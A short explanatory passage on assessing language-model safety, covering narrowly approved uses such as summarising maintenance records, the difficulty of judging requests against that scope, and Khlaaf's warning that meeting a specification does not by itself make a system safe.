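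A company might approve a language model only for summarising English maintenance records that an engineer will check. Assessors could test that use much more thoroughly than a broad one such as "answering questions". Grading requests by their distance from the approved use would be harder, because a small change in wording, such as leaving out the word "not", can reverse the meaning of a record.

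Khlaaf also warns against equating safety with doing what the designers intended. A system can meet its specification and still cause harm, because the specification may be dangerous or incomplete. The result could therefore be unsafe even if a request falls well within a general model's ODD and the model responds exactly as its developers wanted.
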